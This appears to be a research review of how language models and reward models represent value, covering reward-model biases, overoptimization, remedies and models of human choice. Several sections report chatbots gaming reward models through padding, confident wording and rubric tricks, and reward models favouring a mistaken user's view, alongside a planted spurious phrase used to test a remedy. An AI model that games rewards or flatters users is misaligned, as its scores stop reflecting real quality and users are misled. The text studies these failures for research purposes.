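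Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, looked for a more general signal of good and bad. They trained language models to navigate a text maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. One emoji brought a reward and another a punishment. The models' average internal activity for moves that ended in reward pointed in nearly the opposite direction from their average activity for moves that ended in punishment.

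Adding the punishment pattern to a model's activity during unrelated tasks made it refuse more requests, lowered its confidence in its answers and made it repeatedly abandon its reasoning. The reward pattern had the opposite effects. Both patterns had these effects even in models that had not been trained on the maze, so the maze training had drawn on a distinction that models already had before it. The effects largely persisted when training on examples replaced reinforcement learning, so they don't depend on a reward signal.

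Han and colleagues interpret the pattern as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and compare it to the common currency in neuroscience. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) points out that a common currency needs both a shared scale and a process that uses that scale to compare options. The experiment measured the pattern mostly after an outcome or just before one. It did not find a separate value for each possible move, or evidence that the pattern updates the stored values used in later choices.

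### Preferences that fit a utility function

Other researchers use a language model's choices to estimate the value it assigns to each option, much as economists do with people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that a single utility function could summarize a model's choices across diverse scenarios, and that more capable models made more coherent choices.

A good fit of this kind doesn't show that the model computes a utility. Williams distinguishes a value scale that reflects preferences from one that generates them. Anyone whose choices are consistent enough appears to maximize a single quantity, however they actually choose. Hayden and Niv make the same point about the brain.

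*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether such utilities affect anything besides the choices used to fit them. The fitted utilities correctly predicted more than 85% of new choices for every combination of model and subject. The models then produced work for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether that outcome had a high or low utility for the model. Judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which, and the paper concludes that the preferences failed to act as incentives. The utilities could still influence choices, since a model might do its best work whatever the prize, but they don't seem to act as a general motive.

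The strongest evidence for a value signal that produces choices comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the model's internal activity when it read that task alone. For new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. A probe on a separate network that encodes the content of text predicted the utilities less accurately, so the signal contained more than the task's topic.

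When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe began to score harmful tasks above harmless ones, but the probe on the separate network did not. The researchers also changed the signal directly by adding the first probe's direction to Gemma's activity for one task and subtracting it for the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when they subtracted the direction and about 99% of the time when they added it. A random direction had no effect.

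The case for a common currency in the brain lacks an experiment that changes only a shared value signal and then measures choices. Even in Gemma, though, the signal is at most part of the explanation for the model's choices. Williams notes that removing it left the model's natural choices almost unchanged, and that steering had no effect in the larger Qwen model. The probe also separated true statements from false ones, so it may respond to something broader than preference, such as whether a text is suitable for the model to produce.

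Probing a network does not always reveal what kind of value it encodes. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to identify which of two replies a person had preferred. The paper's first version reported 95% accuracy and concluded that the network encodes preference as a comparison between replies. With better controls, accuracy fell to 61–65%. Kirin also withdrew the conclusion, because a linear probe that reads the difference between two replies gives the same answer as one that scores each reply and subtracts. The same algebra applied to the monkeys' choices between two drinks.

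### From similar behaviour to a shared computation

Language models learn from human writing, which contains many choices, complaints and recommendations that depend on the available alternatives. A model that imitates this writing could reproduce a human bias without the process that causes it in people. The training text may also include published accounts of the experiments.

A human-like bias in a language model is stronger evidence of a shared computation when the bias would be unlikely without one. Suppose someone is 20% confident that language models compute value as the brain does, and thinks a relative value bias would appear with a probability of 0.9 if they do and 0.8 if they only imitate human text. Finding the bias should raise that person's confidence to 22%. A result with a probability of 0.9 under shared computation and 0.1 under imitation would raise it to 69%.

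Tests would be more informative if they measured details that human writing seldom describes, such as exactly how a value falls as the range of options widens, or how much weight each feature gets. They would also have to vary the wording while keeping the payoffs the same, since rewording alone removed the bias in GPT-4 Turbo. Tests of reward models would need responses matched for emotional tone and word frequency.

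To compare reward models with the brain directly, researchers could record activity in regions such as the vmPFC while people read a chatbot's responses and choose between them, then have a reward model score the same responses. The scores and the recordings could correlate just because both track how cheerful or clear a response is. The scores would therefore have to predict brain activity better than those features do, and better than the underlying language model did before its reward training.

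Participants would also need to see each response alongside different alternatives. If the brain normalizes value, its signal for a response should change with the alternatives, but an ordinary reward model's score can't change with them. The score could therefore match only a value that the brain computes before normalization, and researchers would have to separate the signals before and after normalization in their recordings. Monkeys can't read, which rules out most single-neuron methods, and fMRI may be too slow to separate the signals. Electrodes in epilepsy patients are perhaps the best remaining option.

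No published study appears to have made this comparison. The closest precedent is a study in which Iigaya and colleagues compared the layers of a rating network with the brain's responses to paintings. But the participants rated the paintings rather than choosing between them, so the study could not test whether the network and the brain respond in the same way when the alternatives change.

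## Surface features and responses unlike the training data

A reward model that relies on surface proxies such as length, formatting or tone can fail when someone changes the form of a response but not its content, or when a chatbot in training learns to raise its score through form alone.

### How a reward model learns a surface proxy

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the problem with a causal diagram. Some properties of a response determine how good it is, such as whether its facts are right. Others, such as length, only tend to accompany good answers. If $z^{c}$ stands for the properties that determine quality and $z^{nc}$ for those that accompany it, an ordinary reward model's score $r$ for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ can depend on both:

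$$(x,y) \rightarrow z^{c} \rightarrow r \qquad\qquad (x,y) \rightarrow z^{nc} \rightarrow r$$

The path through $z^{nc}$ is the surface proxy. Without it, padding an answer would not change its score. But the model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict which response won.

Suppose annotators always choose the correct answer, regardless of length, but the correct answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. The network detects length perfectly but identifies the correct answer only 70% of the time, whatever the lengths. The loss is then lowest when the network adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to an answer's score for being longer and ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for seeming correct.

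When the two clues conflict, the longer answer scores 0.54 higher, so this reward model always picks the longer answer. It is right on 80% of held-out pairs. On new pairs, its accuracy falls to 50% if length is unrelated to correctness, and to 20% if the shorter answer is correct in 80% of pairs. A model that ignored length would have been right 70% of the time in all three cases.

If the network gets better at detecting correctness and is right 90% of the time, seeming correct adds 2.20 to an answer's score, which outweighs length. The reward model is now 90% accurate on all three kinds of pair. But it still adds 1.39 to the longer answer's score, so a chatbot trained on its scores would gain by padding. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can therefore fail to reveal a proxy that strongly affects training.

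Real reward models have many such clues. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when developers compress many human criteria into one number, the features that survive tend to be easily measured.

### Changing the form or the meaning

Researchers can test whether a reward model uses a proxy by changing the form of a response while keeping its meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the RewardBench test in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing both responses or adding typos. In RewardBench's maths questions, every correct solution gave its final answer in a box and every incorrect one gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

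Some of the other changes pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The best of seven ordinary reward models on the original test lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. Three generative reward models had similar drops in accuracy.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, varied meaning as well as form. They used GPT-4o to produce correct and subtly wrong answers, each in short, detailed, and detailed and formatted versions. In one example, a sentence correctly explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only from 4.48 to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. In the hardest part of the test, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of 2024 preferred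 the correct answer only 46.6% of the time.

Newer models do better on standard tests. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) gave reward models one good response and three bad ones to choose from, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% across six areas. It scored 98.4% on spotting answers that missed the point of the question, 77.6% on maths, and 66.3% on checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

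One of the six areas, called Ties, tests the size of the scores as well as their order. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the right answers. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would fail, and would train a chatbot to answer "red" every time.

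### Length, hedging and flattery in recent models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. For school maths problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 words, and then with a padded version of that correct answer, averaging 477 words. An older DeBERTa-based model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

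All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models still gave the higher score to the one that sounded certain.

To test for flattery, the researchers included the user's suggested answer in each question. They used only questions that each model got right without a suggestion, so the errors in the last column are not due to ignorance.

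| Reward model | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |

The larger Skywork-Qwen model did much better than the smaller one, although both were trained the same way. The Skywork-Llama model, which led RewardBench 2, still favored a mistaken user's view in almost a third of cases.

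Fein and colleagues also found that scores correlated with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some were positive and others negative, so a general preference for familiar text, like the preference for common words described earlier, can't fully explain them.

### Biases that people share

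If annotators prefer lists, a reward model that scores lists higher is predicting their values correctly, even if the developer does not want a chatbot that writes lists. The model is relying on a surface proxy only if people do not share that preference.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same set of comparisons.

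People and reward models both favored responses with lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested this preference. The training data showed it too. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses had a list or similar structure, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time.

For jargon and vagueness, by contrast, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, because they favoured technical or vague wording far more often than people did. In the training sample, a response with jargon beat one without it only 54.4% of the time, so the models seem to have turned a slight tendency in the labels into a strong one. Across all five features, the amount of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with reward model preference.

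Flattery was harder to classify. Reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did overall, but their choices differed from people's on about 40% of individual pairs. A reward model can therefore match how often people prefer flattery without having learned when they prefer it.

The people in this experiment were not the annotators who labelled the training data, and the rewriting made each feature more noticeable than usual. Still, the results for lists and jargon are so far apart that these two factors are unlikely to explain the gap.

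Labels can also come from AI systems. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model with a separate, readable weight for each named behaviour. Its labels came from the language model Gemma, which was following written principles that discouraged flattery, but the fitted weight on flattery was still positive. Because the weights are readable, developers could see the problem and require that weight to be zero or negative, which an ordinary reward model doesn't allow.

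### Responses that training produces

Researchers chose the responses in all of these tests, whereas a chatbot in training tends to find responses that score too highly.

Suppose that answers of 100, 200 and 300 words have true qualities of 5, 8 and 9, and that a reward model has learned the straight line that best fits them. The line rises by 2 for every 100 words and is within 0.7 of the true quality of all three answers. If true quality then falls to 8, 5 and 0 at 400, 500 and 600 words, the line predicts 11.3, 13.3 and 15.3. A chatbot trained on these scores improves until its answers reach 300 words, then gets worse while its score keeps rising.

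Gao and colleagues measured this effect, called overoptimization, in learned reward models in 2022. They found that true quality, as estimated by a separate "gold" reward model, rises, peaks and then declines as training continues.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a different kind of score. A language model, rather than a reward model trained on comparisons, checked each response against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The score was the weighted share of criteria that the response met. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on medical questions using scores from a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the chatbot's answers to a separate set of medical questions.

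Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises.

A rubric does not learn proxies from annotators' choices as a reward model does, but it can still be exploited when some of its criteria are vague and the same for every question. For example, a chatbot can satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always worked. Ignoring half of the criteria reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

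Learned reward models can fail more severely, and their accuracy on fixed pairs may not predict these failures. The study with the causal diagram compared a standard reward model with InfoRM, which compresses the network's internal state to filter out irrelevant information. On unfamiliar maths problems, the standard model picked the better solution 83.0% of the time and InfoRM 82.5%. The researchers then trained a chatbot with each reward model. The chatbot solved 80.0% of the unfamiliar problems before this training. Afterwards, it solved 83.1% with the standard model but only 49.9% with InfoRM.

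Removing one proxy can also push training towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot on the Skywork-Llama reward model's score minus a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

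A likely reason is that hedging adds words, so the length penalty further lowered the scores of hedged answers, which the reward model already scored low. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have thought the repair had worked.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this blind spot is general. They construct four cases with the same reward model, repair and benchmark results, but different starting chatbots. In one case, the repair succeeds. In two, it shifts training onto another proxy, with an overall gain in only one of them. In the fourth, it makes responses worse without any such shift. Developers can't distinguish these cases by any score on the benchmark, even if it includes the true quality of every response, because the outcome depends on what the chatbot goes on to write. They have to train a chatbot with the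 repaired model, then measure the quality of its responses and the surface features that the repair didn't target. The researchers surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none that had been reported with all the evidence needed.

### How well the remedies generalize

Some remedies change the training data. Wu and colleagues paraphrased each response and penalized the reward model for scoring the two versions differently. This also made the model less sensitive to other changes, including ones unlike paraphrasing. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which a good response beats a bad one rewritten to include, for example, jargon. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, which the models had not favoured more than people did.

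Fein and colleagues removed the direction in the network's internal state that best separated long answers from short ones, without changing the training. This brought the link between length and score close to zero on new maths problems and raised the accuracy of the top-scoring answer out of 64 from 62.1% to 62.8%. When they tried the same method on flattery, they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

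Causal methods are meant to block every proxy at once, without anyone having to list the suspected ones first. CausalRM, the method that accompanies the causal diagram, splits the network's internal state into two parts and computes the score from only one. A second scorer is trained to predict the annotators' choices from the other part, while the network is trained to make those predictions fail. This is meant to leave everything relevant to quality in the part that determines the score.

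To test CausalRM, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones, which made the phrase a proxy for preference. Compared with training on clean data, a standard reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue and 5.8 on unfamiliar kinds, while CausalRM lost 1.7 and 1.1.

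The reason this works isn't obvious, because the planted phrase did predict the labels. Nothing in the comparisons marks it as irrelevant, so the method could have put it in the part that determines the score. Lamparth and colleagues point out that comparisons alone cannot fully separate the causes of quality from features that accompany it. CausalRM's results are therefore evidence that the method often helps, but they don't show that it has found the causes of quality.

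Distillation uses a generative language model as a teacher. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the teacher correct a rejected response with as few edits as possible, so the two versions differed mainly in quality. The teacher also scored how much better the corrected version was. The table shows how this and two of the other remedies performed on data unlike their training data.

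| Remedy | Test | Standard model | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on paraphrases | reWordBench, difficult conversations | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| CausalRM | Unfamiliar maths | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| CausalRM | Unfamiliar dialogue | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Distillation, no existing preference labels | RM-Bench, hardest part | 13.6% | 32.2% |
| Distillation, with existing labels | RM-Bench, hardest part | 43.2% | 42.0% |

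Most of the gains are small. Even with the largest, the reward model still chose the more elaborate wrong answer about two-thirds of the time, and that gain disappeared when the developers already had good labels. CausalRM's advantage was larger when it was used to train a chatbot, which solved 89.6% of unfamiliar maths problems, compared with 83.1% for a chatbot trained with the standard reward model.

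Judges that can reason in words before deciding do clearly better when an answer can be checked. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% in maths, 12 points above the Skywork model, but 80.5% at spotting answers that missed the point, 18 points below Skywork. Much stronger judges are available now, but a capable judge can still have a strong bias. The language models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges favoured flattery more than people did.

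Combining several reward models in an ensemble removes errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. This limit is serious if the ten reward models that scored whole vocabularies are typical, because their rankings agreed with each other much more than with people's. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce exploitation of such errors but don't eliminate it.

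### A test with new combinations

People may value a new option by combining memories of similar ones, weighing its features, or imagining the outcome. An ordinary reward model most resembles weighing features, because its last layer computes a weighted sum of numbers in the network's internal state. But each number can represent a combination of features, so the sum need not weigh each feature separately. Rubrics and the readable weights in *From Constitutions to Control* weigh features more literally.

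A judge that reasons in words comes closer to imagining the outcome, since it can work through what would happen if someone followed the advice, but its written reasoning may not determine its verdict. A judge with similar past cases in its prompt would be the nearest equivalent to combining memories. These are similarities of design, and only tests of the models' behaviour can show whether they generalize as people do.

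Confidence makes a correct answer more useful and a wrong one more harmful, so its value should depend on whether the answer is correct. In the hedging results, however, the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to favour confident wording whether the answer was right or wrong, as if they were adding a fixed bonus. Confident wrong answers were probably not new to these models, so the results only hint at how they would score a new combination of features.

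A better experiment would use two qualities that are each familiar and good but clash when they occur together, like jam and smoked fish on a cracker. For example, a prompt could describe two invented cleaning products that each remove stains but give off a poisonous gas when mixed. The training comparisons would include responses that recommend neither product, only the first, or only the second, but never both. The researchers would then score all four kinds of response and calculate:

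$$I = r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{second}} + r_{\text{neither}}$$

If the reward model only adds up qualities, $I$ is zero. The unknown constant for each prompt cancels because it is added twice and subtracted twice. The same quantity can be calculated from people's choices, using the log odds in place of the difference between two scores.

Suppose people prefer each product alone to neither 80% of the time, which corresponds to a value difference of 1.39. A reward model that adds these values would score the two together 2.77 above neither and predict that 94% would choose both. If people notice the gas and only 5% choose both, the true difference is −2.94, and $I$ is −5.72.

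Half of the invented pairs should be harmless when mixed, so that a reward model can't succeed by marking down every combination. The responses should match in length and tone. Researchers would need to test the underlying language model before reward training, because it may already have learned about dangerous mixtures. They should also collect choices from people, who may miss the warning too. A reward model that fails in the same cases as people would resemble human valuation more closely than one that never fails.

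Further versions could help separate the three methods. If a few training examples of other dangerous mixtures help only with products that closely resemble them, the model is probably relying on similar cases. If a judge without such examples succeeds when it can reason in words but fails when it must answer immediately, it is probably working out the consequences.

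## Putting models of human choice into reward learning

An ordinary reward model treats every label as if the annotator had judged both responses on a fixed scale. If annotators instead adapt to the range of quality in the responses they have recently read, the scores will partly depend on how the developer grouped the responses into batches.

### When the model assumes the wrong kind of rater

Suppose annotators compare two responses, with qualities of 55 and 50, in two kinds of batch. With range normalization, as in the earlier example, the normalized gap between them is 0.135 when quality in the batch runs from 18 to 55, and 0.333 when it runs from 40 to 55. If the chance of picking the better response is a logistic function of six times this gap, annotators pick it 69% of the time in the first kind of batch and 88% in the second.

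A developer who pools equal numbers of labels from both contexts sees the better response win 79% of the time. Bradley-Terry converts this to a score gap of 1.30, which matches neither the first context (0.81) nor the second (2.0). If nine in ten labels came from the wide batches, the gap would be 0.90, even with the same responses and annotators. These numbers are illustrative, and real annotators may adapt much less.

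The better response still scores higher in this example, but pooling can reverse the order of two responses that annotators never compare directly. Suppose a response worth 50 loses to one worth 55 in batches with a range of 15, and to one worth 60 in batches with a range of 37. The reward model learns gaps of 2.0 and 1.62, so it ranks the response worth 55 above the one worth 60.

A developer who knew each batch's range could undo the distortion by multiplying each gap by the range and dividing by six, which gives 5 points in both of the original contexts. But if annotators don't adapt and the gap is 1.30 everywhere, the same correction gives 8.0 points in wide batches and 3.3 in narrow ones. Modeling the raters' psychology therefore helps only if the model is accurate.

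### Judging decisions by what was possible

Some reward models score an agent's behaviour instead of text. Annotators compare two short clips, and the model usually assumes that they prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret, or how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is:

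$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $V^*$ is the most reward an agent could still collect from a given position. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and two clips start five steps from the goal. After two steps, one agent is three steps from the goal and the other is seven. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

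Knox and colleagues showed people clips of a van that earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. A model based on regret predicted 1,812 preferences from 50 people with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for a model based on summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made, so the improvement was modest.

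The regret model also learned more efficiently. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, it produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both always produced one. The researchers had collected extra comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

The paper also proves that preferences based on regret contain enough information to recover the best behaviour, while preferences based on summed reward sometimes don't. For example, a gamble might have equal chances of losing 10 points and winning some other amount. Someone who judges only outcomes prefers a win to playing safe, and playing safe to a loss, whether the win is worth 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth 11.

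This model uses the best possible value from a clip's starting point as a reference. When two clips start in the same place, that value cancels out, and the model's remaining advantage is that it considers where each clip ends. That advantage disappears for two complete responses to the same prompt, because nothing follows either one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) notes that most training of language models concerns such single-step decisions. Regret would matter more for long conversations or agents that take many actions. Hejna's group has since used regret to derive a method that trains an agent directly from preferences, without first learning a reward function.

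### Letting the comparison choose the features

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) observes that most alignment research doesn't check whether its models capture how people decide. One well-studied possibility is that people attend to whatever differs most between the options. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, built this into the Bradley-Terry model. In their version, each option has a list of features with fixed weights, but a comparison uses only the few features on which the two options differ most.

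Suppose three responses have these scores, and accuracy, clarity and warmth all have a weight of 1:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

All three total 6, so a rater who counted everything would have no preference. A rater who uses only the largest difference prefers A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for warmth, each 88% of the time. The model can therefore explain circular choices while assuming one underlying ranking.

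In Bower and Balzano's real example, people compared how compact voting districts look, picking district A over B 100% of the time, B over C 67% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, A should beat C even more reliably than it beats B. Bower and Balzano suggest that A's outline stands out next to B or C, while B and C are similar enough that people have to consider every feature.

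This model works from features, so it can make predictions about new options. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) presents an earlier model that adjusts each option's value according to the other options in the set. Bower and Balzano point out that this earlier model cannot predict choices involving options that were not in its training data.

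Later tests were less favourable to the salience model. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues compared it with several rivals on four sets of human choices. One rival, from *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020), lets the weight of each feature depend on the average features of the available options. De Peuter and colleagues' own model assumes that people combine a noisy sense of each option's overall value with noisy judgments of which option is ahead on each feature. The table shows each model's total loss, where lower is better.

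| Choices between | Bradley-Terry | Salient features | Shifting weights | Noisy comparison | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The salience model did no better than Bradley-Terry on any of them, even for voting districts. The best model in each row reduced the loss by about 2% to 6%.

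The noisy-comparison model is meant to explain decoy effects. In De Peuter and colleagues' example, 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% choose London, both with free coffee. Adding a third option, London without coffee, raises the share who choose London with coffee to 40%. A chooser who is unsure how good each trip is can still tell that one London trip beats the other, which is some evidence that it is a good choice. The model therefore produces the effect without assuming that people's underlying preferences change.

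Annotators who see two responses at a time have no such decoy in front of them. The shifting-weights model can still improve predictions for pairs, as it did for voting districts, but some of that improvement may not require context at all. With a single feature $x$, a base weight $w$ and a shift $a$, the predicted difference between two options is:

$$\Big(w + a\,\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\Big)(x_1-x_2) = \Big(w x_1 + \frac{a x_1^2}{2}\Big) - \Big(w x_2 + \frac{a x_2^2}{2}\Big)$$

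The right-hand side is the difference between two fixed scores that follow a curve. A neural-network reward model can already learn such a curve, so it may gain less from shifting weights than a simple weighted sum does. With several features, shifting weights can also produce circular preferences, which no fixed score can.

*DeepHalo* (2026) uses a neural network to learn context effects and lets researchers control how many options can interact. It lists language model alignment as one use of choice models. But the four datasets above describe each option with a short list of known features, and a chatbot's response doesn't come with such a list.

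### A reference point in the training objective

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its inspiration from prospect theory. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use it to train a chatbot from single responses that people have marked as good or bad, with no separate reward model. As in direct preference optimization (DPO), the implied reward $r$ is the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made a response. The value of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is:

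$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off. Training minimizes the average of $\lambda - v$, where the weight $\lambda$ is $\lambda_D$ for good responses and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones.

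The reference point, $z_0$, is the average implied reward of the chatbot's current responses. It therefore measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting version and isn't directly connected to what a user expects. Generating new responses to calculate it would be slow, so the method pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the implied rewards of these pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

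Suppose training has made a good response 20 times more likely, so $r$ is 3.0. With $z_0$ at 1, $\beta$ at 0.1 and a weight of 1, its value is 0.55. If training had made the chatbot's typical responses more likely by the same factor, $z_0$ would also be 3.0 and the value would be 0.50, the same as before training. To increase the value, the chatbot has to learn what distinguishes the good response from its typical ones.

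KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter chatbot's scores on school maths problems and a set of hard reasoning tasks after training with either DPO or one of several versions of KTO.

| Training method | Maths | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO, default settings | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
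| KTO with a curve like DPO's | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| KTO with bad responses weighted double | 47.0% | 30.5% |

Removing the reference point lowered scores by about 4 points on each test, while changing the shape of the curve lowered them by 9 to 11. KTO's curve flattens in both directions, so responses with extreme implied rewards hardly affect training. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this helps keep the chatbot from learning from mislabelled examples, though it could also keep it from learning from difficult but correct ones.

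KTO's default settings give good and bad responses equal weight, so they include no loss aversion. Doubling the weight on bad responses comes close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people, but it made the chatbot worse on both tests. The labels in this experiment were synthetic. The results show that KTO is a useful training method, but they are weak evidence that its resemblance to human valuation is the reason it works. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

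These benchmarks test what the chatbot can do. They don't show whether KTO's implied reward predicts people's judgments of new responses better than an ordinary reward model does.

KTO left out another part of prospect theory, in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, added it by limiting how much each token can affect training and by regularly updating the reference model. On instruction-following, chatbots trained on their own fresh responses had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of chatbots trained on a fixed dataset. The new method closed this gap for KTO, DPO and GRPO, provided that the fixed data was good and the starting model was already fairly likely to produce it.

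The explanation based on human perception assumes that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary outcomes. But the method also worked on maths, where a program can check the answer and human perception seems irrelevant. On maths, the researchers could collect new training responses up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy. This result makes it more likely that the changes help training for reasons unrelated to how people perceive probability.

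### Changing the raters instead

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's choices fit the model. They used driving tasks like Knox and colleagues' and aimed for choices based on either summed reward or regret. In one experiment, they displayed the relevant number beside each clip. In others, they taught people to calculate it, or only reworded the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage choices based on summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage choices based on regret.

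The table shows whether people's choices moved significantly towards the intended model, and whether the learned reward function then led to better driving more often.

| Change | Summed reward: choices | Summed reward: driving | Regret: choices | Regret: driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Moved | Better | Moved | Better |
| Teach, same task | Moved | Worse | Moved | Better |
| Teach, then switch to a new task | Moved | Better | No change | Better |
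| Reword the question | Moved slightly | Better | Not significant | Better |

Teaching people to use summed reward in the same task made their choices fit the model better but made the learned reward function worse. A developer who measured only the fit would have counted the training as a success. The researchers attribute the worse reward function to information that Knox and colleagues had found missing from preferences based on summed reward.

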